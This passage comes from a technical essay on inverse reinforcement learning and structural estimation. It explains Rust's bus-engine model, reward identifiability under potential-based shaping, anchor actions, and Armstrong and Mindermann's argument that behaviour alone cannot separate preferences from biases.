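Maximum likelihood gives the same weights. For one feature, let F(s,a) be its expected discounted total under the model, from the present month onward, after action a in state s. Let F̄(s) be the average of F(s,a) over the actions in s, weighted by the model's choice probabilities. F(s,a) is also the rate at which Q(s,a) rises with the feature's weight, so the log-probability of a recorded choice changes with that weight at the rate F(s,a) − F̄(s).

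Now add up these rates along a recorded path, discounting later months. F(s,a) consists of this month's feature plus the discounted F̄ expected for next month. On average, that second part cancels the −F̄ in next month's term. All that survives the cancellation is

(the feature total in the record) − (the feature total the model expects)

The likelihood is highest when this difference is zero, which is the matching condition of maximum causal entropy. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that Ziebart's method follows the slope of the likelihood in Rust's method whenever rewards are linear in features.

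With discounting, the match is exact only if the likelihood also gives less weight to later choices. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024) define the likelihood this way in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, whereas Rust counted every month equally. Given enough data from a correct model, both versions give the same reward weights, but their estimates can differ when the record is short.

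### Two algorithms

Rust called his procedure the nested fixed point algorithm. He first divided mileage into 90 bands of 5,000 miles and estimated the transition probabilities by counting. In a typical month, a 1975 bus stayed in its band 39 per cent of the time, moved up one band 60 per cent of the time and moved up two 1 per cent of the time. He then guessed the two cost parameters. An inner loop solved the soft Bellman equation for that guess across all 90 bands, which took about a minute on an IBM PC. The softmax rule turned the solution into a probability of replacement at each mileage, and Rust used these to calculate the probability of Zurcher's actual decisions under that guess. An outer loop adjusted the guess to raise that probability, solving the equation again each time, until no adjustment raised it further.

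The maximum-entropy algorithm adds up the features in the expert's recorded behavior and starts with an initial set of weights. It solves the soft Bellman equation for those weights, a step IRL researchers call the backward pass. A forward pass then calculates how often the resulting policy would visit each state and take each action, which gives the predicted feature totals. The algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the gap between the recorded and predicted totals, then repeats both passes. For example, if the current weights predicted that Zurcher would replace 40 engines when he had replaced 60, the algorithm would lower its estimate of the replacement cost.

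Both algorithms solve the decision problem again for every guess, which is impractical when there are millions of states. In 1993 Hotz and Miller avoided this by estimating the policy directly from how often people took each action, then using it to calculate the future part of Q. Sanghvi and colleagues show that this method has the same mathematical form as the other two, with an approximate Q in place of the exact one. Hotz and Miller's method is faster but less precise, because errors in the estimated policy carry over into the rewards.

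More recently, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) kept the same softmax model in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. Their method, GLADIUS, trains one neural network to represent Q and another to represent the expected value of the next state, using recorded transitions without estimating their probabilities. It then gets the reward by subtracting the discounted expected value from Q. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also keeps the softmax rule but lets the rewards and transition probabilities take any form. Rawat and Rust mention a 2026 estimator by Oğuz and Bray that speeds up the computation by up to a thousand times. They also warn that methods that learn from recorded transitions still assume that people's expectations match what happens.

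Not every IRL method is equivalent to structural estimation. In their early work, Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the expert beats every alternative policy by a clear margin, and they did not model noise. In *Essays in Econometrics and Machine Learning*, O'Briant compared a max-margin method like this with Rust's method in simulations. The max-margin method was slightly less accurate but required solving the decision problem only a twentieth as many times. On data from New York taxi drivers, a wider range of reward functions also qualified as good explanations under the max-margin method.

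### What the randomness stands for

Rust attributes the randomness in Zurcher's decisions to payoffs that the observer cannot see. His estimates imply that these payoffs are large. For the newer buses, one model unit is worth about $810, so the hidden payoff from each action has a standard deviation of about $1,040 a month. By comparison, a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs only about $235 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. Hidden factors such as full service bays and drivers' reports may matter that much, but the formula would give the same figure if Zurcher had been inconsistent.

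Taken literally, the entropy bonus is a taste for being unpredictable, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would have one. Zeng and colleagues describe a more plausible reading, in which the agent picks at random by default and must spend more effort on processing information the further it departs from this. If every state offers the same number of actions, this effort equals a constant minus the entropy bonus, so penalising it leads to the same behaviour. Matějka and McKay derived the softmax rule in a similar way in 2015, for a person who decides how much to find out about her options before making a single choice.

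No record of states and actions can distinguish hidden payoffs from an entropy bonus. Kang's theorem holds for any rewards and any transition probabilities, so an experiment that changed the price of engines or the length of bus routes would not help either. An investigator would need other evidence, such as a monthly record of whether a service bay was free. If that information made Zurcher's decisions much easier to predict, it would suggest that hidden payoffs influenced them.

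The theorem applies only if hidden payoffs are drawn independently each month, and Rust's data cast doubt on that assumption. If it held, Zurcher's previous decision would not help predict his next one after allowing for mileage. Rust found that it did help for the newer buses (p = 0.004), but not clearly for the older ones (p = 0.15). He suspected lasting differences between individual buses. Such differences would fit an explanation based on hidden payoffs, but they are a problem for the simple version of either model.

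The remaining explanation is that the agent makes mistakes, which is the view Ramachandran and Amir took when they introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. An analyst starts with a prior, a probability for every candidate reward function, and updates it using the agent's choices. The result is a spread of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate. To calculate how probable a choice is under a given reward, Bayesian IRL applies the softmax rule to the ordinary Q, which comes from the Bellman equation with the maximum in it. This means the agent plans as if all its later choices will be optimal, but sometimes makes mistakes. The ordinary Q distinguishes the method, since economists have also done Bayesian estimation with the soft Q.

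Suppose a traveller can leave from North station or South station. North has one good train, worth 10 to her, and one terrible train, worth 0. South has two good trains, each worth 10. The trip is short enough to ignore discounting. With the ordinary Q, both stations are worth 10, so she picks each half the time. With the soft Q, South is worth 0.69 more (the logarithm of 2), so she goes there two-thirds of the time.

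Hidden payoffs explain the difference, because one of South's two good trains may be less crowded on a given day and the traveller can take that one. The difference also makes sense if choosing precisely takes effort, because at North she has to take care to avoid the terrible train. The traveller in Bayesian IRL considers neither point when she picks a station.

The choice of Q therefore changes the reward that an analyst infers. If the traveller goes to South two times in three, an analyst with the soft Q can conclude that she has no preference between the stations themselves. An analyst with the ordinary Q will conclude that she prefers South by 0.69. They could test who is right if the railway replaced one of South's good trains with a terrible one. The soft model predicts that she would then split her trips evenly, while the ordinary one predicts that she would still go to South two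 times in three.

Bayesian IRL still treats errors as unsystematic and worse mistakes as always less likely. Describing a traveller who consistently misreads the timetable would require a different model.

### Route recommendations and car taxes

The Google Maps project and the Danish car-tax study used inferred preferences for different purposes. The Google Maps researchers learned how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and used this to recommend routes. Even if the learned reward had reflected a habit rather than a preference, the recommendations could still have matched the routes people take.

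Gillingham and colleagues, who studied the Danish tax, concluded that most Danes would gain from cheaper new cars and more expensive petrol. This is a claim about welfare as well as behaviour. It requires that people's preferences stay the same when the tax changes, and that the estimated reward is the right one among the many that could fit the same choices.

Rust's bus study shows how much a forecast can depend on the model. At the actual price of engine parts, $4,343 for the 1975 buses, the forward-looking and short-sighted models of Zurcher predict the same number of replacements. At lower prices the short-sighted model predicts many more replacements than the forward-looking one, and at higher prices many fewer. Since the price had hardly varied, nobody could tell from past purchases which forecast was better.

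Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study in which Todd and Wolpin estimated a structural model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would respond.

Such a test cannot check a welfare claim in the same way, because welfare also depends on what the randomness represents. In the soft model, South's second good train is worth 0.69 to the traveller. If that figure reflects hidden payoffs, she gets a better journey on average, and an economist should count it as a benefit. If choosing precisely takes effort, the second train spares her some of it. But if the analyst added the entropy bonus only to make the model's choices as noisy as hers, the 0.69 is no benefit to her, although the model predicts her journeys equally well.

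## Which different rewards could lie behind the same choices?

Suppose that the softmax rule, with the soft Q, describes a worker's choices exactly, that she has correct beliefs about where each action leads, and that the analyst knows her discount factor. With unlimited data, the analyst could learn the probability of every action in every state. Infinitely many reward functions would still fit those probabilities, and they can differ on which of two jobs she would rather be in.

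### What the choice probabilities leave out

Dividing one softmax probability by another in the same state cancels the denominator. Taking logs gives

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Choices determine the differences between action values in a state, but not their level. If a worker stays in her job in four months out of five, the action value of staying exceeds that of leaving by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The two values could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100.

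Rawat and Rust make the same point by counting. Each state has one unknown reward per action, but the choice probabilities in that state must add up to 1, so there is one fewer independent probability than there are rewards.

The missing number is the state value V(s). Under the softmax rule, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), and by the soft Bellman equation Q(s,a) is the reward plus the discounted V of the next state. Putting the two together gives

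r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The data supply log π and p, but not V. The analyst can choose any value for each state, and exactly one reward function will then make the observed policy optimal and give the states those values. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) builds on this result, which comes from a 2021 paper by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch.

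The identification theorem follows. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy exactly when some function Φ of the state satisfies

r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + Φ(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

If two rewards give the same policy, writing the previous equation for each and subtracting gives this formula, where Φ is the difference between the two state values.

For the other direction, adding the shaping term to r₁ changes the action values from Q₁(s,a) to Q₁(s,a) + Φ(s). These new values satisfy the soft Bellman equation because raising every action value in s′ by Φ(s′) also raises log Σ exp by Φ(s′), and in the equation this increase cancels the −βΣpΦ in the new reward. The equation has only one bounded solution, so these are the right values. Adding Φ(s) to every action value in s multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax rule by exp Φ(s), so the policy doesn't change.

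One can think of Φ(s) as a bonus the person receives on arriving in state s, after her previous action's reward has been reduced by the bonus's expected discounted value. Over time, these bonuses and deductions cancel on average, except for the bonus for her starting state, which she gets whatever she does.

Ng, Harada and Russell described such changes in 1999 and called them potential-based reward shaping. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, in dynamic discrete choice, shaping is essentially the only way to change the reward without changing the choices. Cao and colleagues proved a corresponding result for agents with an entropy bonus.

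### A reward that fits anyone

The simplest list of state values is all zeros. The reward is then the log of the policy, r(s,a) = log π(a|s), and it fits perfectly whatever the person does. Suppose a man draws a ball each month from a bag of five and quits his job if he draws the only black one. Under the log-policy reward, he is an optimal planner who quits with probability 0.2 each month.

A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that someone is maximising anything, unless the analyst has restricted the reward in advance. It also isn't evidence that the person looks ahead, because the log-policy reward fits equally well at any discount factor. Rust could test whether Harold Zurcher was short-sighted only because Rust's model required running costs to follow a simple curve in mileage. If Rust had allowed a separate reward for each action at each mileage, a short-sighted model would have fitted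 the records as well as a far-sighted one.

### One worker, two rewards

A small example shows how much can depend on the missing numbers. Each month, a worker stays in her old job with probability 0.8 and leaves for a new, permanent one with probability 0.2. In the new job, she only chooses between taking the bus and cycling to work, and she does each half the time. Her discount factor is 0.9.

| State and action | Probability | Reward A | Reward B |
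|---|---|---|---|
| Old job, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Old job, leave | 0.2 | −1.61 | −10.61 |
| New job, bus or bicycle | 0.5 each | −0.69 | 0.31 |

Reward A is the log of the probabilities. Reward B adds a shaping term with Φ equal to 10 in the new job and 0 in the old one. In the new job, this term adds 10 and subtracts 0.9 × 10, so the reward for each month there is 1 higher. The reward for leaving the old job now is 9 lower, and the reward for staying in it is unchanged.

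Under A, a month in the new job is worse than a month in the old one, and leaving carries a fairly small penalty, whereas under B the new job is better but the penalty for leaving is extremely large. The worker behaves the same way in both cases. Under B the new job has a state value of 10, so the action value of leaving is −10.61 + 9, or −1.61, the same as under A.

Suppose the new firm stops hiring and the worker knows it. She can still resign and apply, with the same immediate reward as before, but she will end up back in her old job. Under A she would still try in 20 per cent of months, because every state has the same value and the prospect of the new job never affected her choice. Under B she would try in about 0.003 per cent of months, because she would accept a lower immediate reward and gain nothing later.

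Or suppose someone offers to move her to the new job for free. The offer is worth 0 to her under A and 10 under B. An official deciding whether to pay for relocations would need to know whether A or B is right, but couldn't tell from her record of staying and leaving.

The two rewards also lead to different predictions about other people. A colleague with the same tastes but less patience (a discount factor of 0.8) would leave in 20 per cent of months under A, but in only 0.4 per cent under B.

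### Predictions that do not depend on the choice of reward

Some forecasts are the same under every reward that fits. Suppose the government permanently offers a subsidy worth 1, in the model's units, to anyone who leaves the old job. This adds 1 to the reward for leaving under both A and B, so the two rewards still differ by the same shaping term and lead to the same policy. Under both, a worker's monthly chance of leaving rises from 20 to about 26 per cent. It would rise to 40 per cent if the subsidy lasted only one month, because the worker could not put off the decision and still collect it. Under both rewards, a worker in the old job also gains 0.75 from the permanent subsidy.

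For a subsidy in dollars, the analyst would also need a conversion like Rust's between dollars and model units. A tax on cars likewise changes what people pay for an action, so forecasting its effects may be safer than forecasting what people would do if cars lasted longer.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, adds two more kinds of safe prediction. One is how a person would behave if some actions were no longer available, for example because a hospital restricted the treatments its doctors may use. Removing an action doesn't change the consequences of the others. This differs from the case of the firm that stopped hiring, where the worker could still apply but the transition probability changed because applying could no longer lead to a job.

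The other is the difference in value between two policies, when the person starts from the same state and faces the same transition probabilities and discount factor. Under both A and B, the worker's rewards add up to −2.2 if she stays in the old job for good and −7.8 if she leaves at once, so staying is better by 5.6, leaving aside the hidden payoffs or the bonus for randomness. Shaping adds the starting state's Φ to the value of every policy, so it cancels when two policies are compared. An analyst can therefore compare policies using the log of the choice probabilities in place of the true reward. Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to compute valid confidence intervals for such comparisons when the estimates come from flexible machine-learning methods.

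The free move to the new job involves comparing two starting states, so the same trick does not work there. It also generally fails when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues found in 2021 that predictions of behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the restrictions an analyst imposes on the reward, but that important classes of prediction are robust to them.

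### Anchor actions

For the remaining predictions, the analyst has to get the missing number for each state from another source. Economists usually assume they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. All other rewards then follow in three steps.

First, by the softmax rule, the anchor action aₛ has the action value V(s) + log π(aₛ|s). Second, by the soft Bellman equation, the same action value is r(s,aₛ) plus the discounted V of the next state. Setting the two equal gives

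V(s) = r(s,aₛ) − log π(aₛ|s) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,aₛ) V(s′)

This equation has one unknown, V. It is a Bellman equation for a person who always takes the anchor action, so it has a single solution, which we can find by starting with a guess for V and repeatedly updating it. Putting V into the earlier formula for r(s,a) then gives the reward of every other action.

Suppose the analyst assumes that staying in the old job and taking the bus to the new one both have a reward of 0. The value of the new job then satisfies V = 0.69 + 0.9V, which gives 6.9, and the value of the old job satisfies V = 0.22 + 0.9V, which gives 2.2. The reward for leaving is −1.61 + 2.23 − 0.9 × 6.93, or −5.6.

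If a month of taking the bus to the new job is really worth 0.5, the same calculation puts the reward for leaving at −10.1. An error of 0.5 in one anchor therefore produces an error of 4.5 in the reward for leaving, and the worker's choices fit both sets of rewards perfectly.

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong forecasts. Kang is right that the assumption rules out no behaviour, but for the same reason, choice data cannot reveal a wrong anchor. Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless, like moving the zero on a thermometer. But an analyst who sets an anchor in every state picks a separate zero for each one, and the differences between those zeros affect the inferred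 rewards and possibly the forecasts.

The anchors only need to be right relative to one another. Kang gives engine replacement as the anchor in Rust's bus study. Rust actually estimated the replacement cost, but he assumed it was the same at every mileage, so only a constant common to all the rewards remains undetermined.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the analyst can replace the single known reward with each state's average reward over some fixed mix of actions. This helps if a separate dataset records rewards directly, because the analyst can calculate the averages from it. It helps less if the analyst assumes that the average is zero in every state. In the worker's case, that assumption would rule out one job being better than the other overall.

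An anchor is most believable when one of the actions is quitting. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, studied 15 months of reading and payment records from a serialized fiction platform. Readers can pay for the next episode, wait until it becomes free, or give up on the story. Lee and colleagues use giving up as the anchor, assuming that it has a reward of 0 and leads to a state with a value of 0.

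With this anchor, the value of being at a given point in a story is minus the log of the chance that a reader gives up there. For example, if 20 per cent of readers give up at the first episode and 5 per cent at the second, the two points are worth 1.6 and 3.0. With a discount factor of 0.9 per episode, the reward for reading the first episode is −1.3, so people read it for the sake of what comes next.

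Lee and colleagues found two main groups of readers, those who pay and those who wait, who together account for most of the reading and nearly all of the purchases. In their simulations, giving readers free access could increase what they later bought. According to Rawat and Rust, free access does this by getting readers who are willing to pay through the weaker episodes. The recommended policy is to charge for the most gripping ones. This advice depends on separating the pleasure of an episode from the anticipation of the next, which in turn depends on the anchor, the assumption that giving up has a reward of zero. That assumption is plausible if readers who leave spend their time in much the same way wherever they stopped, but less so if giving up just before the last episode is especially annoying.

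### Rewards that depend only on the state

Machine-learning researchers have more often assumed that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. This rules out any shaping term that differs between two actions in the same state. In the worker's case, staying leads to the old job and leaving leads to the new one, so the term is the same for both actions only if Φ is the same in both jobs. Shaping can then only add the same constant to every reward.

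If the new job's reward is 0, the worker's choices now imply that a month in the old job is worth 0.62. Under this interpretation, she usually stays because she likes the old job better. The analyst hasn't discovered this, having assumed from the start that moving has no cost.

Fu, Luo and Levine used such rewards in adversarial IRL, which sets two programs against each other. One program learns a policy. The other is a classifier that looks at a single move, meaning a state, an action and the next state, and estimates whether the expert or the learner made it. The classifier gives each move a score

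f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s)

and puts the probability that the expert made it at exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's current policy. The learner adjusts its policy so that its moves look more like the expert's, the classifier adjusts g and h to catch it out, and so on. The hope is that g ends up as the reward while h absorbs any shaping.

If the learner comes to match the expert exactly, the classifier can only guess, so it gives every move a probability of one half. This happens when exp f equals π(a|s), so f is the log of the expert's choice probability. Kang points out that an economist gets the same information by counting choices. The training therefore adds no evidence about the reward, and recovering the reward depends on whether f splits into g and h in only one way.

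Kang proves that it does under four conditions, and shows how the method can fail if any one of them is missing. First, the true reward and g must depend only on the state. Second, each action must lead to one certain next state, because h(s′) depends on what happened next, whereas the expert's choice probability does not. Third, chains of state pairs must link all the states, where the two states in each pair can both follow from a third and h will therefore have the same error in both. Fourth, training must reach the point where the learner exactly matches the expert.

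When the conditions roughly hold, adversarial IRL can recover a reward that lets an agent adapt to changes that copying the expert cannot handle. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. An earlier adversarial method, which imitates the expert without separating out the shaping, failed completely. With the reward from adversarial IRL, the ant could learn a new way to crawl.

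People's decisions rarely meet the conditions. Rawat and Rust note that payoffs in economics usually depend on the action, since buying something or moving house has its own cost. Lee and colleagues applied adversarial IRL to their readers but let the reward depend on the action, so they needed the exit anchor.

### Watching people in more than one environment

Rewards A and B lead to different behaviour when the worker's circumstances change, so an analyst who observes her before and after a change may be able to tell which is right. Suppose half of all applications to the new firm start to fail. Under A the worker would keep applying in 20 per cent of months, while under B she would cut back to 0.7 per cent.

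This could still leave a third reward that fits both records. Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether one exists. In each environment, the reward equals log π(a|s) + V(s) − βΣpV, with that environment's own policy, transition probabilities and state values. The reward is the same in both environments, so the two expressions must be equal for every action in every state. This gives linear equations with two unknowns per state, which are the state's values in the two environments.

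The data fix the reward up to a constant exactly when the number of independent equations is one less than the number of unknowns. The worker's problem has two states and therefore four unknowns, and three of its equations are independent, so it passes this test. Cao and colleagues had already stated an equivalent condition, but in a form that is hard to check. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make a problem pass when it should fail, so Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for that case.

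A test of the method used simulated agents in a grid of 100 squares. Each move went astray at random with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. The method recovered the true reward up to a constant. Because the agents followed the softmax rule exactly, the result confirms the mathematics but provides no evidence about people.

No number of environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, changes regardless of what anyone does. Suppose the worker dislikes rain equally whatever she is doing. Rain then lowers the reward of every action by the same amount, and she can't do anything to prevent it. Her dislike never affects her choices, so they can't reveal it. The same is true for the person who would rather no hurricane struck Puerto Rico.

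Data that don't fully identify the reward may still be enough to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues added wind to a grid, so that each move also carried the agent one step downwind. They could not recover the reward, but after observing four agents in four wind patterns, they could predict the best policy under any other pattern. They found a similar result in a standard model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies randomly. Data from two environments with small productivity shocks did not determine the reward, but were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment where the shocks were at least 15 times larger.

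Observing two people in the same environment can also help identify the reward if one is more patient than the other. In the worker's case, a less patient colleague with the same tastes would let us distinguish A from B, because the colleague would leave in 20 per cent of months under A and 0.4 per cent under B. Rolland and colleagues show that this works under the same condition on the transition probabilities as the state-only assumption, but allows the reward to depend on the action. They assume that both discount factors are known. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues that uses differences in people's planning horizons to identify the discount factors as well.

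All these comparisons require the reward to stay the same while something else changes. Colleagues who differ in patience may well differ in other tastes too. A worker followed over time may come to resent a firm that keeps rejecting her, and the analyst could then mistake a drop in her applications for evidence for B. With two environments, the equations sometimes contradict each other, which would show that an assumption is wrong, but with few states and actions there may be too few equations to reveal a contradiction.

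### Fewer parameters

In practice, many researchers assume a formula for the reward with only a few unknown numbers, as Rust did for running costs. Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward exactly in the investment model after they assumed that it was a weighted sum of the firm's output, its remaining capital and its new investment. No added constant was left undetermined, because no weighted sum of these features is the same in every state.

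Unlike an anchor, a formula with few parameters can be tested, because most patterns of behaviour will not fit it. But several formulas may fit equally well, as Rust's cost curves did. Each formula also excludes most of the possible shaping terms, whether or not the analyst has reason to.

### Field experiments

An experiment can test a structural model on behaviour that the analyst did not use to fit it. Rawat and Rust count Todd and Wolpin's forecast as accurate. In the experiment behind that forecast, the Mexican government paid families in randomly chosen villages to send their children to school, and families in the other villages were the control group.

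The forecast's accuracy is good evidence that the model captured how families respond to money, which a simple summary of the control group's behaviour could not have shown. It is much weaker evidence that the estimated rewards were the right ones among those that fit. A payment for attending school is like the subsidy for leaving the old job. Rewards that differ only by shaping give the same forecast for such a payment, so Todd and Wolpin's forecast could have been just as accurate with a differently shaped reward.

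Rawat and Rust say that Lee and colleagues passed the same kind of test. Lee and colleagues' abstract mentions only the platform's records and simulated pricing policies, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was.

A change in waiting times would be more informative, because it changes what happens after a reader decides to wait. In *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, Lee, Kumar and Sudhir studied a natural experiment in which a fiction platform shortened the wait for free episodes across 10,000 series with more than a million users. People read substantially more. Moderate cuts could increase revenue, but drastic ones could lead readers to wait for episodes they would otherwise have bought. If a model with the exit anchor predicted these responses from data collected before the change, that would support the anchor as well as the fit.

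## Can preferences be told apart from mistakes and false beliefs?

Anchors, new environments and field experiments narrow down the reward only if the analyst knows how the person turns rewards into choices. So far, that has meant the softmax rule with correct beliefs. But people procrastinate, give in to temptation and misjudge their chances. An analyst who must infer these failings as well as the reward faces much more ambiguity than reward shaping creates.

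The man who scrolls on his phone until one in the morning may enjoy scrolling more than he values sleep. He may value sleep more but give in to temptation, or he may wrongly believe that he can't fall asleep before one anyway. A record of his behavior fits all three explanations.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, which maps every possible reward function to a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and errors, and her policy is p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an analyst knows her policy for every situation the person could face, and ask what the analyst can infer about R.

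Without further assumptions, behavior reveals nothing about preferences. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) fits the behavior. The man with the phone could want to sleep, to scroll, or to become a concert pianist, if his planner makes him scroll regardless.

An analyst can often separate two rewards that differ only by shaping by watching the person in a new environment. That doesn't help tell her preferences apart from mistakes or false beliefs, because the planner can specify her behavior separately for each environment.

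This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. A software assistant's regret under a reward function R is the value it loses compared with the best policy for R. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the best policy into the worst. The assistant's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the gap between the best policy and the worst, so at least one of them is at least half the gap. Everitt and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2017. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to an assistant that cannot rule out any reward function, and conclude that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function that fits the person's behavior is at least half the worst possible regret.

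### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Armstrong and Mindermann found three absurd pairs that do very well on this measure. Applied to the man with the phone, they are:

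| Planner | Reward function | Implied account of the man |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns his actual policy | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants exactly what he does and never errs |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst option |

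If a pair fits his behaviour, applying its planner to its reward gives his policy. This step adds very little complexity, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each pair in the table is the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

The true pair could at best be as simple as these three. Even if the shortest description of the man's behaviour derives it from his wishes and weaknesses, a program for the first pair in the table can use that description to compute his policy and then discard the wishes.

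Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the alternatives. A pair that matches human judgement has to specify how strong each bias is, and the details look arbitrary. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and people even disagree with their own earlier answers. A pair that reflects someone's judgement therefore contains information that the policy does not.

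The conjecture has no proof, and formally defining a reasonable pair would nearly solve the original problem. If the conjecture is false, preferring simpler pairs no longer favours the absurd ones, but it still cannot identify the true one.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. If (p, R) fits a person's behavior, then so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, because the two sign changes cancel. A chess player who usually wins could be a good player trying to win or a very bad one trying to lose. The two pairs are about equally simple, whether or not the conjecture holds, because two minus signs take almost no code. An assistant that inferred the wrong pair would try to give the person the opposite of what she wants.

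These results depend on the programming language. An object's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages in which a few operations take little code, such as applying a planner to a reward, turning a policy into a reward that favours it, or negating both the planner and the reward.

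Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so a critic can reject this step. However, to choose a language that favours the true pair, the critic would first need to know something about which pair is true. The critic would then be identifying the pair through the choice of language, rather than through simplicity as intended.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the absurd pairs can run about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table. But a pair could still treat the man as wanting nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, wanting to do exactly what he does. Such a pair can divide the complexity between the planner and the reward in any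 proportion, so it can meet the requirement.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions. These concern which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and no amount of observed behaviour could establish them. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that statements about what is cannot imply what ought to be. Economists also make a normative assumption when they assume that people choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann find this assumption acceptable in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal may not have wanted to fail.

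An obvious objection is that people infer one another's wishes all the time and often agree. For example, people who see a man running after a bus assume he wants to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. This is a large concession, since it means that usable assumptions exist and that researchers could try to write them down.

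All inference from data needs assumptions, but an analyst who assumes the wrong planner may never see a failed prediction, because all the pairs of planner and reward function that fit the data predict the same behaviour in every situation. By contrast, a scientist who wrongly assumes that a trend will continue will eventually see it stop.

Asking a man who stays up scrolling what he wants does not avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour. At breakfast he says that sleep would have been better, but any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that statement. The analyst has to assume that he means it. This is a modest assumption, and if it is correct, it favours temptation over a simple love of scrolling as the explanation.

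A better reply is to look at how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and must call or fold against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are opposites in this situation. If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could read her code to see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner.

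The theorem covers only what can be inferred from a policy, so it does not apply to this kind of evidence. Interpreting the code still requires knowing what its variables stand for, which is far harder for a brain than for a program with descriptive variable names. But such evidence can count against the first pair in the table, for example, if the man's decisions turn out to depend on comparing alternatives.

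The choice of pair also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement gets people to buy something they would otherwise have ignored. If the analyst assumes that people always plan rationally, the advertisement must have changed what they want. If the analyst keeps the reward fixed, the same purchases can show that the advertisement made people choose badly. A company that assumes its customers always plan rationally will conclude that its manipulative advertisements satisfy them.

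### Rational expectations

False beliefs create a similar ambiguity even when the person plans perfectly. Her action values depend on the transition probabilities she believes in, p̂, rather than the true ones. An action may attract her because she likes it for itself or because she expects it to lead somewhere good, and her choice probabilities reflect only the sum of these two values.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The analyst can then estimate p̂ by counting how often each outcome occurred, as Rust did with the mileage of Zurcher's buses. The assumption was fairly plausible for Zurcher, who had kept records on his buses for years. It is less plausible for someone deciding for the first time whether to wait for a promotion.

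Recall the worker who wrongly expects a promotion with probability 0.1 each month. Suppose the analyst knows every reward except that of a month in the junior post, and infers from how rarely she leaves that staying has an action value of 24.27. The soft Bellman equation then gives:

- with her actual beliefs, r = 24.27 − 0.9 × (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 24.28) = 1.0
- with rational expectations, r = 24.27 − 0.9 × 24.28 = 2.4

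The first figure is correct. The second is higher than the reward of 2 at the new firm, so the analyst would conclude that she likes her present work better, when she actually likes it half as much.

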